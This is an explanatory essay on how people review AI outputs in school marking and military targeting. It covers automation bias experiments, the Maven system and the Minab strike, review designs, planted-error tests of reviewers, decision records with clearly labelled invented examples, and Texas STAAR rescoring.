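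The problem is also older than AI. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps to identify what it thought was a Yugoslav arms agency in Belgrade. The building was the Chinese embassy, and the airstrike on it killed three people. According to The New York Times, the military planners had assumed the CIA had verified the site.

*TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a Yeshiva World article that draws on Bloomberg, reports that CENTCOM, the Pentagon and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since Minab. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and analysts receive more information from public sources. Staff must also follow stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. These changes address the right problem because they bring in evidence from outside the old record. But Maven still cannot correct the main databases itself, so an error it flags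 will remain there until a person removes it.

Nobody has published test results for the new checks. Albergotti compares military AI with self-driving cars, which he argues have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for The Intercept, found no evidence that Maven's introduction had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. A rise in deaths would not prove that the software caused it, because deaths also depend on the number of strikes. But a force that claims its tool saves civilians should be able to produce figures to support that claim.

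### When the sources are decorative, missing or secret

A citation can support a claim without having influenced it, because the model may write the claim from memory and then attach a passage that happens to fit. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, Jonas Wallat and colleagues found that up to 57% of citations in their experiments were unfaithful in this sense. A user can check for this by removing the cited document and asking again in a new conversation. If the claim comes back unchanged, it probably did not depend on that document.

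A teacher or an analyst can still rely on a passage that supports the claim, as with a model's other reasons. The greater danger is an answer with thirty links that nobody opens. If there is no time to check every link, the claims to check first are those that would change the decision if they were false.

Checking citations also does not uncover documents the tool never retrieved. At Minab, an analyst could have correctly traced the recommendation to the target database and still never seen the 2019 note, because it was in another system. Users therefore need to know which collections a tool searches and which it leaves out, and should search the others themselves for anything that contradicts the answer. A university panel faces a similar problem if its tool can read the student's submitted essay but not the drafts she saved elsewhere.

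Some sources exist but cannot be shown to everyone who asks. An analyst can show a secret report to her commander or a cleared investigator, but not to the family of someone killed in a strike. She can often tell the family how many sources there were, what kinds, how old they were, and whether they were independent of one another. A cleared inspector can then confirm that this description is accurate. Outsiders still have to trust the inspector, but that is better than having to trust the people who planned the strike.

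The aftermath of Minab shows how little information outsiders may get. Officials told reporters the inquiry had been nearly complete for months, while the Pentagon maintained that it was still under way. In October, Bloomberg's sources said senior officials intended to withhold the report until after the November elections. A bill in the House of Representatives would give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, but that would not by itself make it public.

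Students rarely face this obstacle. The main source for a mark is the student's own script, and she can usually ask to see it.

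## Reviewing AI output without deferring to it

A teacher can check an AI mark against the student's script, and an analyst can read the reports behind an AI assessment, but both usually do so after seeing the AI's answer. When a university tells a student that an academic decided her mark, it implies that the academic would have changed the mark if the tool had been wrong. But experiments suggest that reviewers miss many errors, including some obvious ones.

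One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead someone to act on a wrong output, as when a tutor approves a mark of 52 that should have been 60. It can also lead someone to do nothing because the tool raised no alarm, as when an analyst never opens an unflagged message. Another reason is anchoring, the tendency to keep an estimate close to a number one has already seen, whether it came from a machine or a colleague.

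People also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Reviewers therefore have to distinguish a tool's wrong outputs from its right ones, and telling them to distrust the tool would not be enough.

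### The Greek teacher experiment

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 working teachers in Greece a piece of student work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The mark was always wrong. Some teachers saw a checklist with four of the student's five answers correct, so the fair mark was 8. The others saw only one correct answer, so the fair mark was 2. The page randomly attributed the 5 to either a colleague or an AI grading system.

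Each teacher then gave a mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one:

gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who left the mark at 5 had a gap of 3 between their mark and the fair mark in either version. A teacher who raised it to 7 when the fair mark was 8 had a gap of 1.

| Suggested mark | Average gap when a colleague gave it | Average gap when an AI gave it | Adjusted effect of the AI label, with 95% interval |
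|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 larger (0.1 to 0.5 larger) |
| Too generous (5 instead of 2) | 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.1 smaller (0.6 smaller to 0.4 larger) |

For harsh marks, the AI label widened the gap by 22% after adjusting for differences between the teachers, such as subject and county, but by only about 14% in the simple averages. Random assignment should make such adjustments matter little, so this discrepancy makes the size of the effect less certain than its direction. For generous marks, the label made no statistically significant difference, but the interval is too wide to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks.

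A small average difference can include serious errors. The extra 0.3 of a mark would result if one more teacher in ten left the whole three-point error in place and everyone else marked as before.

Reports of the study have concentrated on the label, but the table also shows a larger problem. Even when teachers thought a colleague had given the mark, and had the checklist in front of them, they left on average nearly half of the three-point error uncorrected if the mark was harsh, and almost two thirds if it was generous. Anchoring probably explains much of this. If so, hiding the word "AI" would remove only a small part of the error, and hiding the suggested mark until teachers have chosen their own would remove more. The experiment cannot confirm this, because every teacher saw a suggested mark for that exercise. Some may instead have wanted to give credit for effort.

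The label had a significant effect among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those confident with technology. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* says that younger, better qualified and more tech-confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. The paper is more cautious because the intervals for some of these groups overlap with those for other teachers. The results don't show that older colleagues make safe reviewers, but they also give a head of department no reason to choose the most enthusiastic AI user.

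Scepticism did not protect the students either. The teachers rated the AI grader less favourably than the human one and were, on average, slightly unwilling to let AI grade at all. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*.

It is less clear why the teachers deferred to harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to a belief that the AI was competent, perhaps because strictness looks like rigour. But they also report that teachers rated human graders as more able than AI graders in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The teachers gave these ratings after choosing their marks, so the ratings may partly be justifications of those marks.

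The problem could be better or worse in real marking. Each teacher assessed one exercise in an online survey, with a 50-cent donation to charity as the incentive. A teacher with 200 scripts and a deadline might check less carefully, while one who knows the student might check more carefully. The supposed AI also gave no reasons for its mark, unlike most chatbots.

### Whether explanations help a reviewer

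Showing reviewers an AI tool's reasons does not necessarily help them spot the bad ones. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested explanations on three sets of tasks with an AI about as accurate as the participants. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase that gain. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

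In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested ways to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestions. In their nutrition task, some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions under these conditions than when they were simply shown an explanation, but they still accepted some. They also tended to dislike the versions that helped most, so a department that chooses its review software by staff satisfaction could end up with a version that does less to prevent staff from accepting the AI's mistakes.

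Language models write longer and more fluent explanations than the systems in those experiments. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right, using only its explanation. Across pairs of one right and one wrong answer, people's estimates were higher for the right answer only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The model's own internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time.

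Longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. So if a chatbot explains one mark in a full page and another in a sentence, the longer explanation is no reason to check the first mark less.

People judged better which answers to doubt when the wording of the explanation matched the model's internal confidence, for example when it began with "I am not sure" because the model's probability was low. Their own answers did not improve, however, because they did not know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a correct one. The participants were not specialists, and the models, which included GPT-3.5, are now old. But a tutor marking outside her field, or an officer who cannot read the language of the intercepts, is in much the same position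 as the participants.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions and answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

| What came with the AI's answer | People who answered correctly when the AI was right | People who answered correctly when the AI was wrong |
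|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 22% |
| An explanation | 78% | 17% |
| Sources | 73% | 32% |
| Both | 80% | 23% |

Explanations led people to follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. If these percentages held for a tool that was right nine times in ten, explanations would raise people's overall accuracy from about 63% to 72%. A supplier could truthfully advertise that improvement, but explanations made people worse at catching wrong answers, which is what an institution pays a reviewer to do. People accepted wrong answers least often when given sources alone, though 68% still did.

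Explanations also raised people's average confidence in wrong answers from 4.9 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale, and reduced the share who would have asked a follow-up question from 65% to 28%. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) describes an experiment, completed by 1,364 people, in which confidence rose similarly among those who saw a model's answers, especially if they also saw the model's stated confidence. A reviewer's certainty after reading an AI answer is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right.

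Some explanations did help people catch an error, because they contradicted themselves. When asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, Theta answered yes, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. When a wrong answer came with a contradiction like this, 30% of people answered correctly, compared with 17% when the explanation was consistent. This result is less secure than the others, because only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. It still suggests that it is useful to compare each figure in a rationale with its conclusion before reading the rest.

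Sources can only help people who open them, and 189 of the 308 participants never did. When the AI was wrong, participants who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. The links may not explain the whole difference, because careful people may be more likely to open them. A review form could include a space for the source sentence that supports each important claim, so that reviewers would have to open the source to complete the form honestly.

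None of these experiments tested teachers who could see an AI's reasons while marking. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, a trial that Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) registered in September 2025, would do so. They planned to recruit about 1,500 teachers and give them no AI suggestion, a suggested grade, or a suggested grade with some context and a one-sentence rationale. Some suggestions would be wrong, to test whether the rationale helped teachers reject them. The trial was due to end in January 2026, but its registry entry, last updated in October 2025, lists it as in development and has no results.

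A registry entry by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), *Teacher Biases and AI*, describes a larger trial with 3,000 teachers. The trial compares marking without AI, with an ordinary chatbot, and with an assistant designed to give either fair or harsh guidance. That entry has no results either. For now, a school that expects rationales to make its teachers better reviewers has no evidence for this, and experiments with other tasks suggest otherwise.

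### Experiments on military judgement

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. Participants gave an answer, received advice from a human analyst or an algorithm, and could then change their answer. Those with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm's advice. People with a little knowledge and experience were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew more.

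An hour's introduction to AI might therefore make an officer a worse reviewer than no introduction. The study does not prove this, because it compared different people rather than following anyone through training.

Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and better at judging when to trust the algorithm. The researchers suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it.

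The result is encouraging, but the cadets were answering a 12-minute survey for a small course bonus, which is very different from working in a targeting cell. Fewer than half of those invited completed it. The public had also answered by mid-2023 at the latest, so the cadets' two additional years of experience with chatbots may explain part of the difference. The result need not contradict the finding that tech-confident Greek teachers deferred more, because those teachers rated their own skill with technology, while the cadets had taken courses on how to use AI responsibly.

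There is less evidence about serving officers. Kahn and colleagues cite work by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow in which some military respondents trusted AI in theory but were conservative about how it should be used and overseen. Such attitudes may reveal little about behaviour, as the Greek teachers showed. An experiment in which serving officers reviewed a language model's intelligence summaries, some with planted errors, would be more informative.

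Organisations can also build deference into their routines. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which failures of the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. Human errors and an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings also played a part. Training individual operators to be more sceptical does little if their procedures treat the system's output as the default.

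### What an approval button proves

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on AI in military targeting. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses warned that human approval may not guarantee control. One of them, Mysyshyn, said that an approval button does not prove that a person was in control.

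The Pentagon's public position is that people decide. "AI is not making lethal decisions," Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee, as Lyngaas (2026) reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. Hegseth and Mysyshyn could both be right, because an officer can launch a strike and be legally responsible for it without having had the time or the information to reach a different conclusion.

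Lyngaas explains that the law makes commanders responsible for targeting decisions but does not explicitly limit which steps leading to a strike may use AI. Kahn and colleagues report that, with the Maven system, 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 staff in the Iraq war. That reduction is impressive, but it also removes many people who might have noticed a mistake. Speed makes the problem worse. If ten reviewers have three 12-hour days to approve 1,000 targets, they have about 22 minutes for each one, or about 11 if two people must examine every target.

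Better evidence of control would be that the reviewer had information from outside the tool, enough time to use it, and the authority to reject the tool's output. The Minab reviewers lacked outside information because they relied on the same false record. How often reviewers reject outputs is also useful evidence, but a low rate could mean either that the tool is excellent or that nobody is paying attention.

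Universities also use approval buttons for AI-generated marks. If a system's log shows that a tutor approved 60 essay marks in 20 minutes, an average of 20 seconds each, that is good evidence that she did not read the essays.

### How many errors a review leaves

Suppose a tool produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and reviewers catch 40% of the errors. They correct 20 and leave 30. The error rate falls from 5% to 3%, which is worthwhile, but a person has now approved the other 30 errors.

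Reviewers can also spoil outputs that were right. If e is the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of those errors that reviewers correct, and w the share of right outputs that they make wrong,

errors left in 1,000 outputs = 1,000 × [ e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w ]

If reviewers wrongly change 2% of the 950 correct outputs, they add 19 errors to the 30 they missed. That makes 49 errors after a thousand reviews, one fewer than with no review.

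A second reviewer who also catches 40%, and whose misses are unrelated to the first reviewer's, would reduce the 30 missed errors to 18. She would probably miss more if she saw the first reviewer's approval and the same AI rationale.

Improving the tool can make human review less effective. Kahn and colleagues quote a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. Suppose a new version makes only ten errors in 1,000 outputs, and reviewers trust it so much that they catch none. Ten errors remain instead of 30, but the human review contributes nothing. An institution that has promised students or a court that a person checks each decision would be breaking that promise, even though fewer errors remained.

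### Comparing four review designs

The order in which the person and the tool judge a case affects the time saved and the risk of deference. The table is based on the assumptions that an examiner needs ten minutes to mark a script and three to check an AI mark, and that 100 of 1,000 scripts need a further look in the last three designs.

| Design | How it works | Staff time for 1,000 scripts | Main weakness |
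|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | A person sees the AI mark and approves or changes it | 50 hours | The reviewer anchors on the AI mark |
| Human first | A person records a mark, then sees the AI mark and reconsiders if the two differ | About 184 hours | The person may abandon a sound mark |
| Parallel judgement | A person and the AI mark separately, both marks count, and another examiner settles large differences | About 184 hours | The person and the AI may make the same error |
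| AI as a check | People mark as usual, and the AI only selects scripts for a second examiner | About 184 hours | Examiners may relax because they expect the AI to catch mistakes |

Marking without AI would take about 167 hours. Only the AI-first design saves time, and it does so because people do less of the marking. Williamson acknowledges in her paper for Ofqual that it is hard to add human review without cancelling the gain in efficiency.

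She mentions second-marking only some of the AI's marks as a possible compromise. A random sample of 200 scripts would contain about ten of the 50 errors. If reviewers caught 40% of those, they would correct four errors and leave 46. A sample helps estimate how well the tool performs, but it does almost nothing for students whose scripts are not in it. Experts could instead monitor only the statistics, such as the average mark for each question. They might then notice that the tool had become harsher, but they would not notice that it had misread one student's answer.

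The human-first design protects the reviewer's initial judgement from anchoring and resembles the version of Buçinca's experiment in which people decided before they saw the suggestion. It works only if people record their judgement before the software displays the AI's. A sensible rule is that nobody may then change a mark without naming the passage or criterion that justifies the change. If a teacher gives 13 and the tool gives 10, a misread date in the third paragraph might justify lowering the mark, but the AI's lower mark alone would not.

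*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance, but contextual information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave too little weight to the AI's prediction and treated it as independent of what they already knew, although the two overlapped. An earlier version of the paper (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) concluded that, unless people can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either a person or the AI alone than to a person with AI help.

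These experts deferred too little, while the Greek teachers deferred too much to harsh marks, so an institution cannot assume which mistake its own staff will make. Ofqual does not allow AI as a sole marker, so an English exam board cannot divide whole cases between people and AI. It can divide the work within a case, with software confirming that every page is present and adding up the marks while an examiner judges the argument.

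Using AI to check human marking is the most attractive design for high-stakes exams. Williamson calls quality assurance a promising use and says Ofqual particularly supports work on it. If the AI misses a human error, the student is no worse off than before, provided the examiners have not become careless. Suppose examiners make 50 errors in 1,000 marks, the AI selects 100 scripts that include 30 of those errors, and second examiners correct 24. The review takes about 17 extra hours and leaves 26 errors. Second examiners should see neither the original mark nor the AI's, because they may anchor on either one.

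All four designs have military equivalents. An imagery analyst can write down what she sees before the software displays its label, which takes seconds and is practical even under pressure. For a planned strike, one analyst could work with the tool, another could work from the original reports, and a third could compare their conclusions. A model could also read a finished human assessment and list any reports that seem to contradict it. The slower designs are worth the extra time when a target is fixed and can wait, because a wrong strike, unlike a wrong mark, cannot be corrected.

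In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) also propose that commanders write down their reasoning, that colleagues routinely challenge it, that staff stay able to work without the AI, and that command records note possible biases. These proposals are reasonable, but the article reports no trial of them. It also repeats a claim that people accept wrong automated recommendations 60% to 80% of the time in high-stakes settings. Deference varies so much with the task and the people that a headquarters should not use that range to estimate how often its own staff would accept wrong recommendations.

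### Testing the reviewers

An institution can plant errors to measure how often its reviewers catch them. Someone outside the review team mixes outputs known to be wrong with the tool's real outputs, counts how many of the planted ones the reviewers catch, and removes any they miss before anyone acts on them. Armed forces should do this in exercises, never on a live target list.

If reviewers catch 24 of 60 planted errors, their catch rate is 40%, with a 95% interval from about 29% to 53%. If real errors are about as hard to spot, the reviewers would probably miss between 24 and 36 out of 50. The planted errors should include both overly harsh and overly generous marks, since reviewers may treat the two differently. The organiser should also count how many correct outputs the reviewers changed to incorrect ones.

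The same exercise can test whether the AI's explanations help reviewers catch errors. The organiser shows the explanation for a random half of the outputs and hides it for the rest. If reviewers catch fewer errors when they see the explanation, the software should hide it until they have recorded their own view. This is a small local version of the trial that Goulas and colleagues registered, and a large school could run it in a term.

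Results like these are also useful for training. Megalokonomou is developing a course on AI oversight for teachers, and argues that they need to see how and when their judgement is likely to go wrong. A marker who learns that she missed eight of ten harsh errors knows what to work on, but she would learn nothing new from a general warning that AI makes mistakes.

Reviewers also need to be able to do the work without the tool. The participants in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues could learn to doubt an answer but could not correct it. Williamson lists the loss of assessment expertise as a risk if people do less marking. A junior examiner who has only ever approved AI marks will not acquire the judgement she needs to overrule them, and the same goes for an analyst who has never written an assessment from raw reports. To address this, everyone who reviews AI output could do some cases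 each month with the tool switched off. Those cases would also give the institution new human judgements to test the tool against.

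## Recording the decision and answering a challenge

A student may appeal weeks after a teacher returns her work, and an inquiry may question an officer months after an air strike. By then the supplier may have changed the model, and even an unchanged model may answer the same prompt differently. Anyone who used a generative tool in the decision therefore has to rely on records saved at the time.

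### What to save, and when

The technical part of the record consists of the product, model version, settings, date and time, the full prompt with every attached file, and the complete output. A summary of the output is not enough, because it may leave out the sentence that a student or an investigator asks about. If the tool searched for documents, the record also needs the passages it retrieved. Users often cannot see the exact model version or the supplier's hidden instructions. They can record these as "unknown", and the supplier can look up the version from the date and time if its logs still exist.

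The record should include a saved copy of each source, since web pages change, along with the date it was written and the date when what it describes was observed. It should also list the tests that gave the institution reason to rely on the tool, including the version of the tool and the kind of case they covered. A test on typed essays gives little support for using a newer version to read handwriting.

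The reviewer should record her own view before she sees the tool's output and again afterwards. The first entry is harder to reconstruct later, because a marker who has seen the tool's mark of 57 cannot reliably remember whether she would have given 61 without it. If the two entries differ, she should write down what changed her mind.

The decision-maker then gives her reasons, including the best evidence against the decision and anything nobody checked. Someone who writes her reasons only after a complaint knows what she has to defend, and may sincerely offer reasons that played no part in the decision. A chatbot's explanation of a mark it gave has much the same weakness.

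An institution can use a cryptographic hash to prove that nobody has edited a record since the decision. A hash is a short string of characters that software calculates from a file, and changing a single comma in the file produces a different string. If a department sends the hash to its external examiner on the day of the decision, anyone can later check the file against it. For most schools, emailing the record to a shared mailbox is probably enough.

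Typing a full record might take four minutes per script, or about 67 hours for 1,000. If the software saves the technical part automatically and staff spend one minute on their judgements and reasons, the total falls to about 17 hours. A school could ask for longer notes only near grade boundaries. The records will contain personal data or secrets, so they need restricted access and a deletion date after the last day for a complaint.

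### An invented record of a contested essay mark

In this invented case, a student at an English university receives 58 for an essay on whether the Reform Act of 1832 made Britain more democratic. An upper second starts at 60. She learns that the marker first gave her 61 and lowered it after seeing an AI mark, and she appeals.

| Entry | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| Marker's view before the output, 10:31 | 61. Clear argument, well organised, good use of two historians |
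| Tool | Department's marking assistant, version 3.2, default settings, 14 May, 10:42 |
| Input | All six pages of the essay, the marking criteria and the department's standard prompt |
| Output | 57. Page 3 wrongly claims that the Act gave most working men the vote; the essay cites no historians |
| What the marker checked | The error on page 3 is real, and the main argument depends on it. The second claim is false, because page 2 cites two historians |
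| Tests relied on | 120 earlier essays. Of the 20 closest to a class boundary, the tool put 11 in the right class, so its mark carries no weight here |
| Marker's view after the output | 58. The criteria for an upper second require accurate evidence for the main argument |
| Second marker, who saw neither mark | 58, citing the same error |
| Decision | 58 |

A weak justification would be: "The system rated the essay 57, so we reviewed the mark and settled on 58." A sound one would be: "The main argument depends on the claim on page 3 that most working men gained the vote in 1832. They did not, and the criteria for an upper second require accurate evidence."

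| The student's question | Weak justification | Sound justification, with the record |
|---|---|---|
| What did my essay lack? | No answer | Accurate evidence for its main argument |
| Did an academic form a view of her own? | Unclear | Yes, 11 minutes before the tool ran |
| Did the tool receive the whole essay? | No answer | Yes, all six pages |
| Did the AI's mark pull hers down? | No answer | Possibly, but a second marker who had not seen it also gave 58 |
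| Would every academic give it 58? | No answer | No. Another might reasonably give 60 |

The marker was right to use the tool's point about page 3 once she had confirmed it. Without the second marker, the department would have had trouble showing that she had lowered the mark because of the error, not because of the number 57.

### An invented record of a site assessment

This case is invented too. A military database lists an old customs house in a port town as a militia headquarters, and a planner asks an analyst whether it is still one. The analyst uses a tool that searches and summarises intelligence reports.

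| Entry | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| Analyst's view before the output, 09:10 | Unclear. A militia used the building in 2023. She has read nothing recent |
| Tool | Summarising tool, version 7.1, searching two collections of reports, 3 June, 09:25 |
| Prompt | "What is the customs house used for now?", with no mention of the database label |
| Output | "Very likely a militia headquarters", high confidence, citing six reports |
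| Sources and dates | Four reports repeat one informant's visit in May 2023. One describes a different building. One is an image from 1 June that shows two vans |
| Search outside the tool | The town's website has listed a clinic there since 2024. Images from three mornings in the past week show people queuing at a side door |
| Tests relied on | 60 past sites, 51 correct. Of the nine that had changed use, only four were correct |
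| Analyst's view after the output | Probably a clinic. The militia might still use the cellar |
| Not checked | Nobody has seen inside since 2023 |
| Decision | Treat as civilian, ask the database's owner to correct the entry, and seek a recent source on the cellar |

"The system rated the site high for military use and cited six reports" would be a weak justification for a strike. The sound justification for leaving the site alone would be, "The only evidence of a headquarters is one visit in May 2023. A public listing and this week's images both suggest it is a clinic."

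| The commander's or investigator's question | Weak justification | Sound justification, with the record |
|---|---|---|
| When did anyone last see the militia there? | No answer | May 2023 |
| How many independent sources support the military label? | "Six", which is wrong | One |
| What evidence points the other way? | No answer | For a headquarters, the 2023 visit and perhaps the vans |
| How well does the tool handle sites that have changed use? | No answer | Badly, in a very small test |
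| Who is in the cellar now? | No answer | Unknown, and the record admits it |

In a briefing, the tool's 85% success rate on past sites would hide its poor result on the nine that resemble this one.

### Rescoring state tests in Texas

In December 2023 the Texas Education Agency began using an automated engine to score written answers in STAAR, the state's school tests. According to the agency's technical report, *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, the engine measures grammar, spelling, sentence variety and other features of the writing, along with features related to meaning. For each part of an essay's score, one model is trained to predict the first human scorer's mark and another to predict the second's, and the engine combines the two predictions. The agency says that this isn't AI "such as ChatGPT". In The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade*, the education professor Walter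 Stroup replies that it is still machine learning. Both are right. The engine is not a generative model, so the figures below are not direct evidence about chatbots.

The engine scores every answer first. People then score at least a quarter of the answers: a random sample, the unusual ones, and those the engine scored with low confidence. The human score replaces the engine's.

Requests to rescore reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026, according to *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026), a Texas Tribune report carried by KSAT. People did all the rescoring, and more than 13,300 scores rose, equal to about 21% of the number of requests. The computer scoring engine had originally given 58% of the scores that rose, and people had given the other 42%.

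The engine alone scored about 72% of the answers in spring 2024. If its share was similar in 2026, that split means the engine produced a smaller share of the corrected scores than of all scores. The split doesn't show whether the engine or people make more mistakes, because people receive the odd and borderline answers, and districts choose which tests to challenge.

The agency also does not lower a score after a review, according to Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). A second scorer might agree with the first on 600 of 1,000 essays, score 200 higher and score 200 lower. Under this rule, 200 scores would rise and none would fall, even though the first scorer was neither harsh nor generous on average. Ordinary disagreement between scorers could therefore explain many of the 13,300 increases.

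Fewer than 0.5% of all written reading answers had their scores changed, but the state's error rate could be higher because nobody challenged most of the other answers. The random sample is better evidence. In spring 2024, every question met the report's criteria for agreement between the engine and human scorers, although the company that makes the engine did the analysis.

Challenges still helped some students. In 2025, rescoring moved seven students at one Dallas high school from a fail to a pass in English, which spared some of them a remedial class. Results varied widely between districts in 2026. About 34% of the more than 5,100 tests Dallas submitted received higher scores. KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026) reports that three of the 60 tests Northside submitted reached a higher performance level.

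The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) explains that district staff, not parents, must file rescoring requests, and that the district pays $50 if the score stays the same. If districts paid that fee for every unchanged test in 2026, they spent about $2.6 million in total. One district requested no rescoring because it judged that doing so would not improve its scores or campus ratings. That decision may make financial sense for the district, but a student one or two points short of passing could still benefit from a rescore.

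The agency has since removed part of this obstacle. Since the December 2025 tests, it has automatically rescored reading and English essays when a student is within one point of the next level, according to Texas Education Agency (2026). From spring 2026, staff can also download students' written answers, according to the agency's *Updates for the 2025–2026 School Year*. A teacher can compare the answer with the scoring criteria before deciding whether to challenge the score.

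### The MBA student's complaint

In the adjudicator's July 2025 case, mentioned earlier, an MBA student believed AI had written their feedback. OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) gives more of the university's defence. The student called the feedback too generic to be useful and asked the university to reconsider the dissertation. The university replied that the wording was generic because its markers used a standard scheme and a set template. It also saw no noticeable difference in style between the passages the detector attributed to AI and those it attributed to a person.

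The OIA found the complaint "Not Justified". It relied on the marker's own account, but also on the fact that two people had marked the work and an external examiner had confirmed the quality of the assessment. It treated the complaint about the quality of the feedback as a challenge to academic judgement, which it cannot consider. The student therefore lost without receiving more detailed feedback, which shows that a sound procedure does not guarantee a useful explanation.

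If the marker had used AI, the university would also have needed a note of the marker's view, written before the output appeared, as in the Reform Act record.

A university that accuses a student of using AI has to prove it. The OIA's *Casework note* tells universities to give the student all the relevant evidence, including any detector's report, and to say which part of the work caused suspicion. They should also give clear reasons and keep accurate records of meetings so that the student can appeal effectively. But accurate records don't guarantee a fair decision. In one case a misconduct panel had a full transcript of the student's oral examination, and the OIA still found the complaint "Partly Justified".

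### After-action reviews and investigations of civilian harm

Armed forces examine their own decisions in two different ways. One is the after-action review, a discussion among the people who took part in an exercise or operation, usually soon after it ends. They ask what they meant to happen, what did happen, why the two differed, and what to do next time. The purpose is to learn, and the review works best if a junior analyst can contradict a colonel without fear of punishment.

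For an AI tool, staff can also ask what they expected it to do. Before the Minab strike, some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, though it is not clear why. People familiar with the contracts told the Los Angeles Times that users of such tools often develop an understanding that differs from the contract (*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, 2026). Staff could have exposed that expectation by planting an outdated record in a peacetime exercise and asking in the review afterwards why nobody caught it.

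Investigators of civilian harm try to establish whether an attack hurt civilians and how. They compare reports from the site with the force's own record of strikes, study images and weapon fragments, and interview witnesses and staff. Under a 2023 Pentagon instruction, the test for an initial assessment is whether the harm "more likely than not" resulted from a US operation. Investigators then look for causes in a fuller inquiry.

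Even a full inquiry may not cover who was at fault. When an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March 2026, the Army investigated the facts and circumstances. An official said that looking for wrongdoing would have required a different kind of investigation, according to WSOC-TV's *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses*. A family that asks who approved an AI-assisted target could receive a similar reply, although AI was not the issue in the Kuwait case.

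### What logs can and cannot reconstruct

A log, the record that software keeps automatically, can show that a tool displayed a warning at 14:02, that a major dismissed it at 14:03, and that he approved the target a minute later. But it doesn't record whether he read the warning, or whether a colleague had told him that such warnings were usually wrong. Investigators have to ask him, preferably soon after the decision, before he has had months to think about his answer.

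Logs also need to include a copy of the data as it stood at the time of the decision. The Los Angeles Times reports that Maven combines more than 150 data inputs. If one of them changes an hour after a strike, investigators who open the same screen the next day won't see what the commander saw. A log covers only its own system, so Maven's log could not have revealed the 2019 note about the school.

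Faster tools may leave investigators with less evidence. Staff once took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes before the attack on Iran. When several people work for hours, they tend to produce notes, drafts and emails that may show an investigator whether somebody raised a doubt, but a few minutes with software may leave only the finished list.

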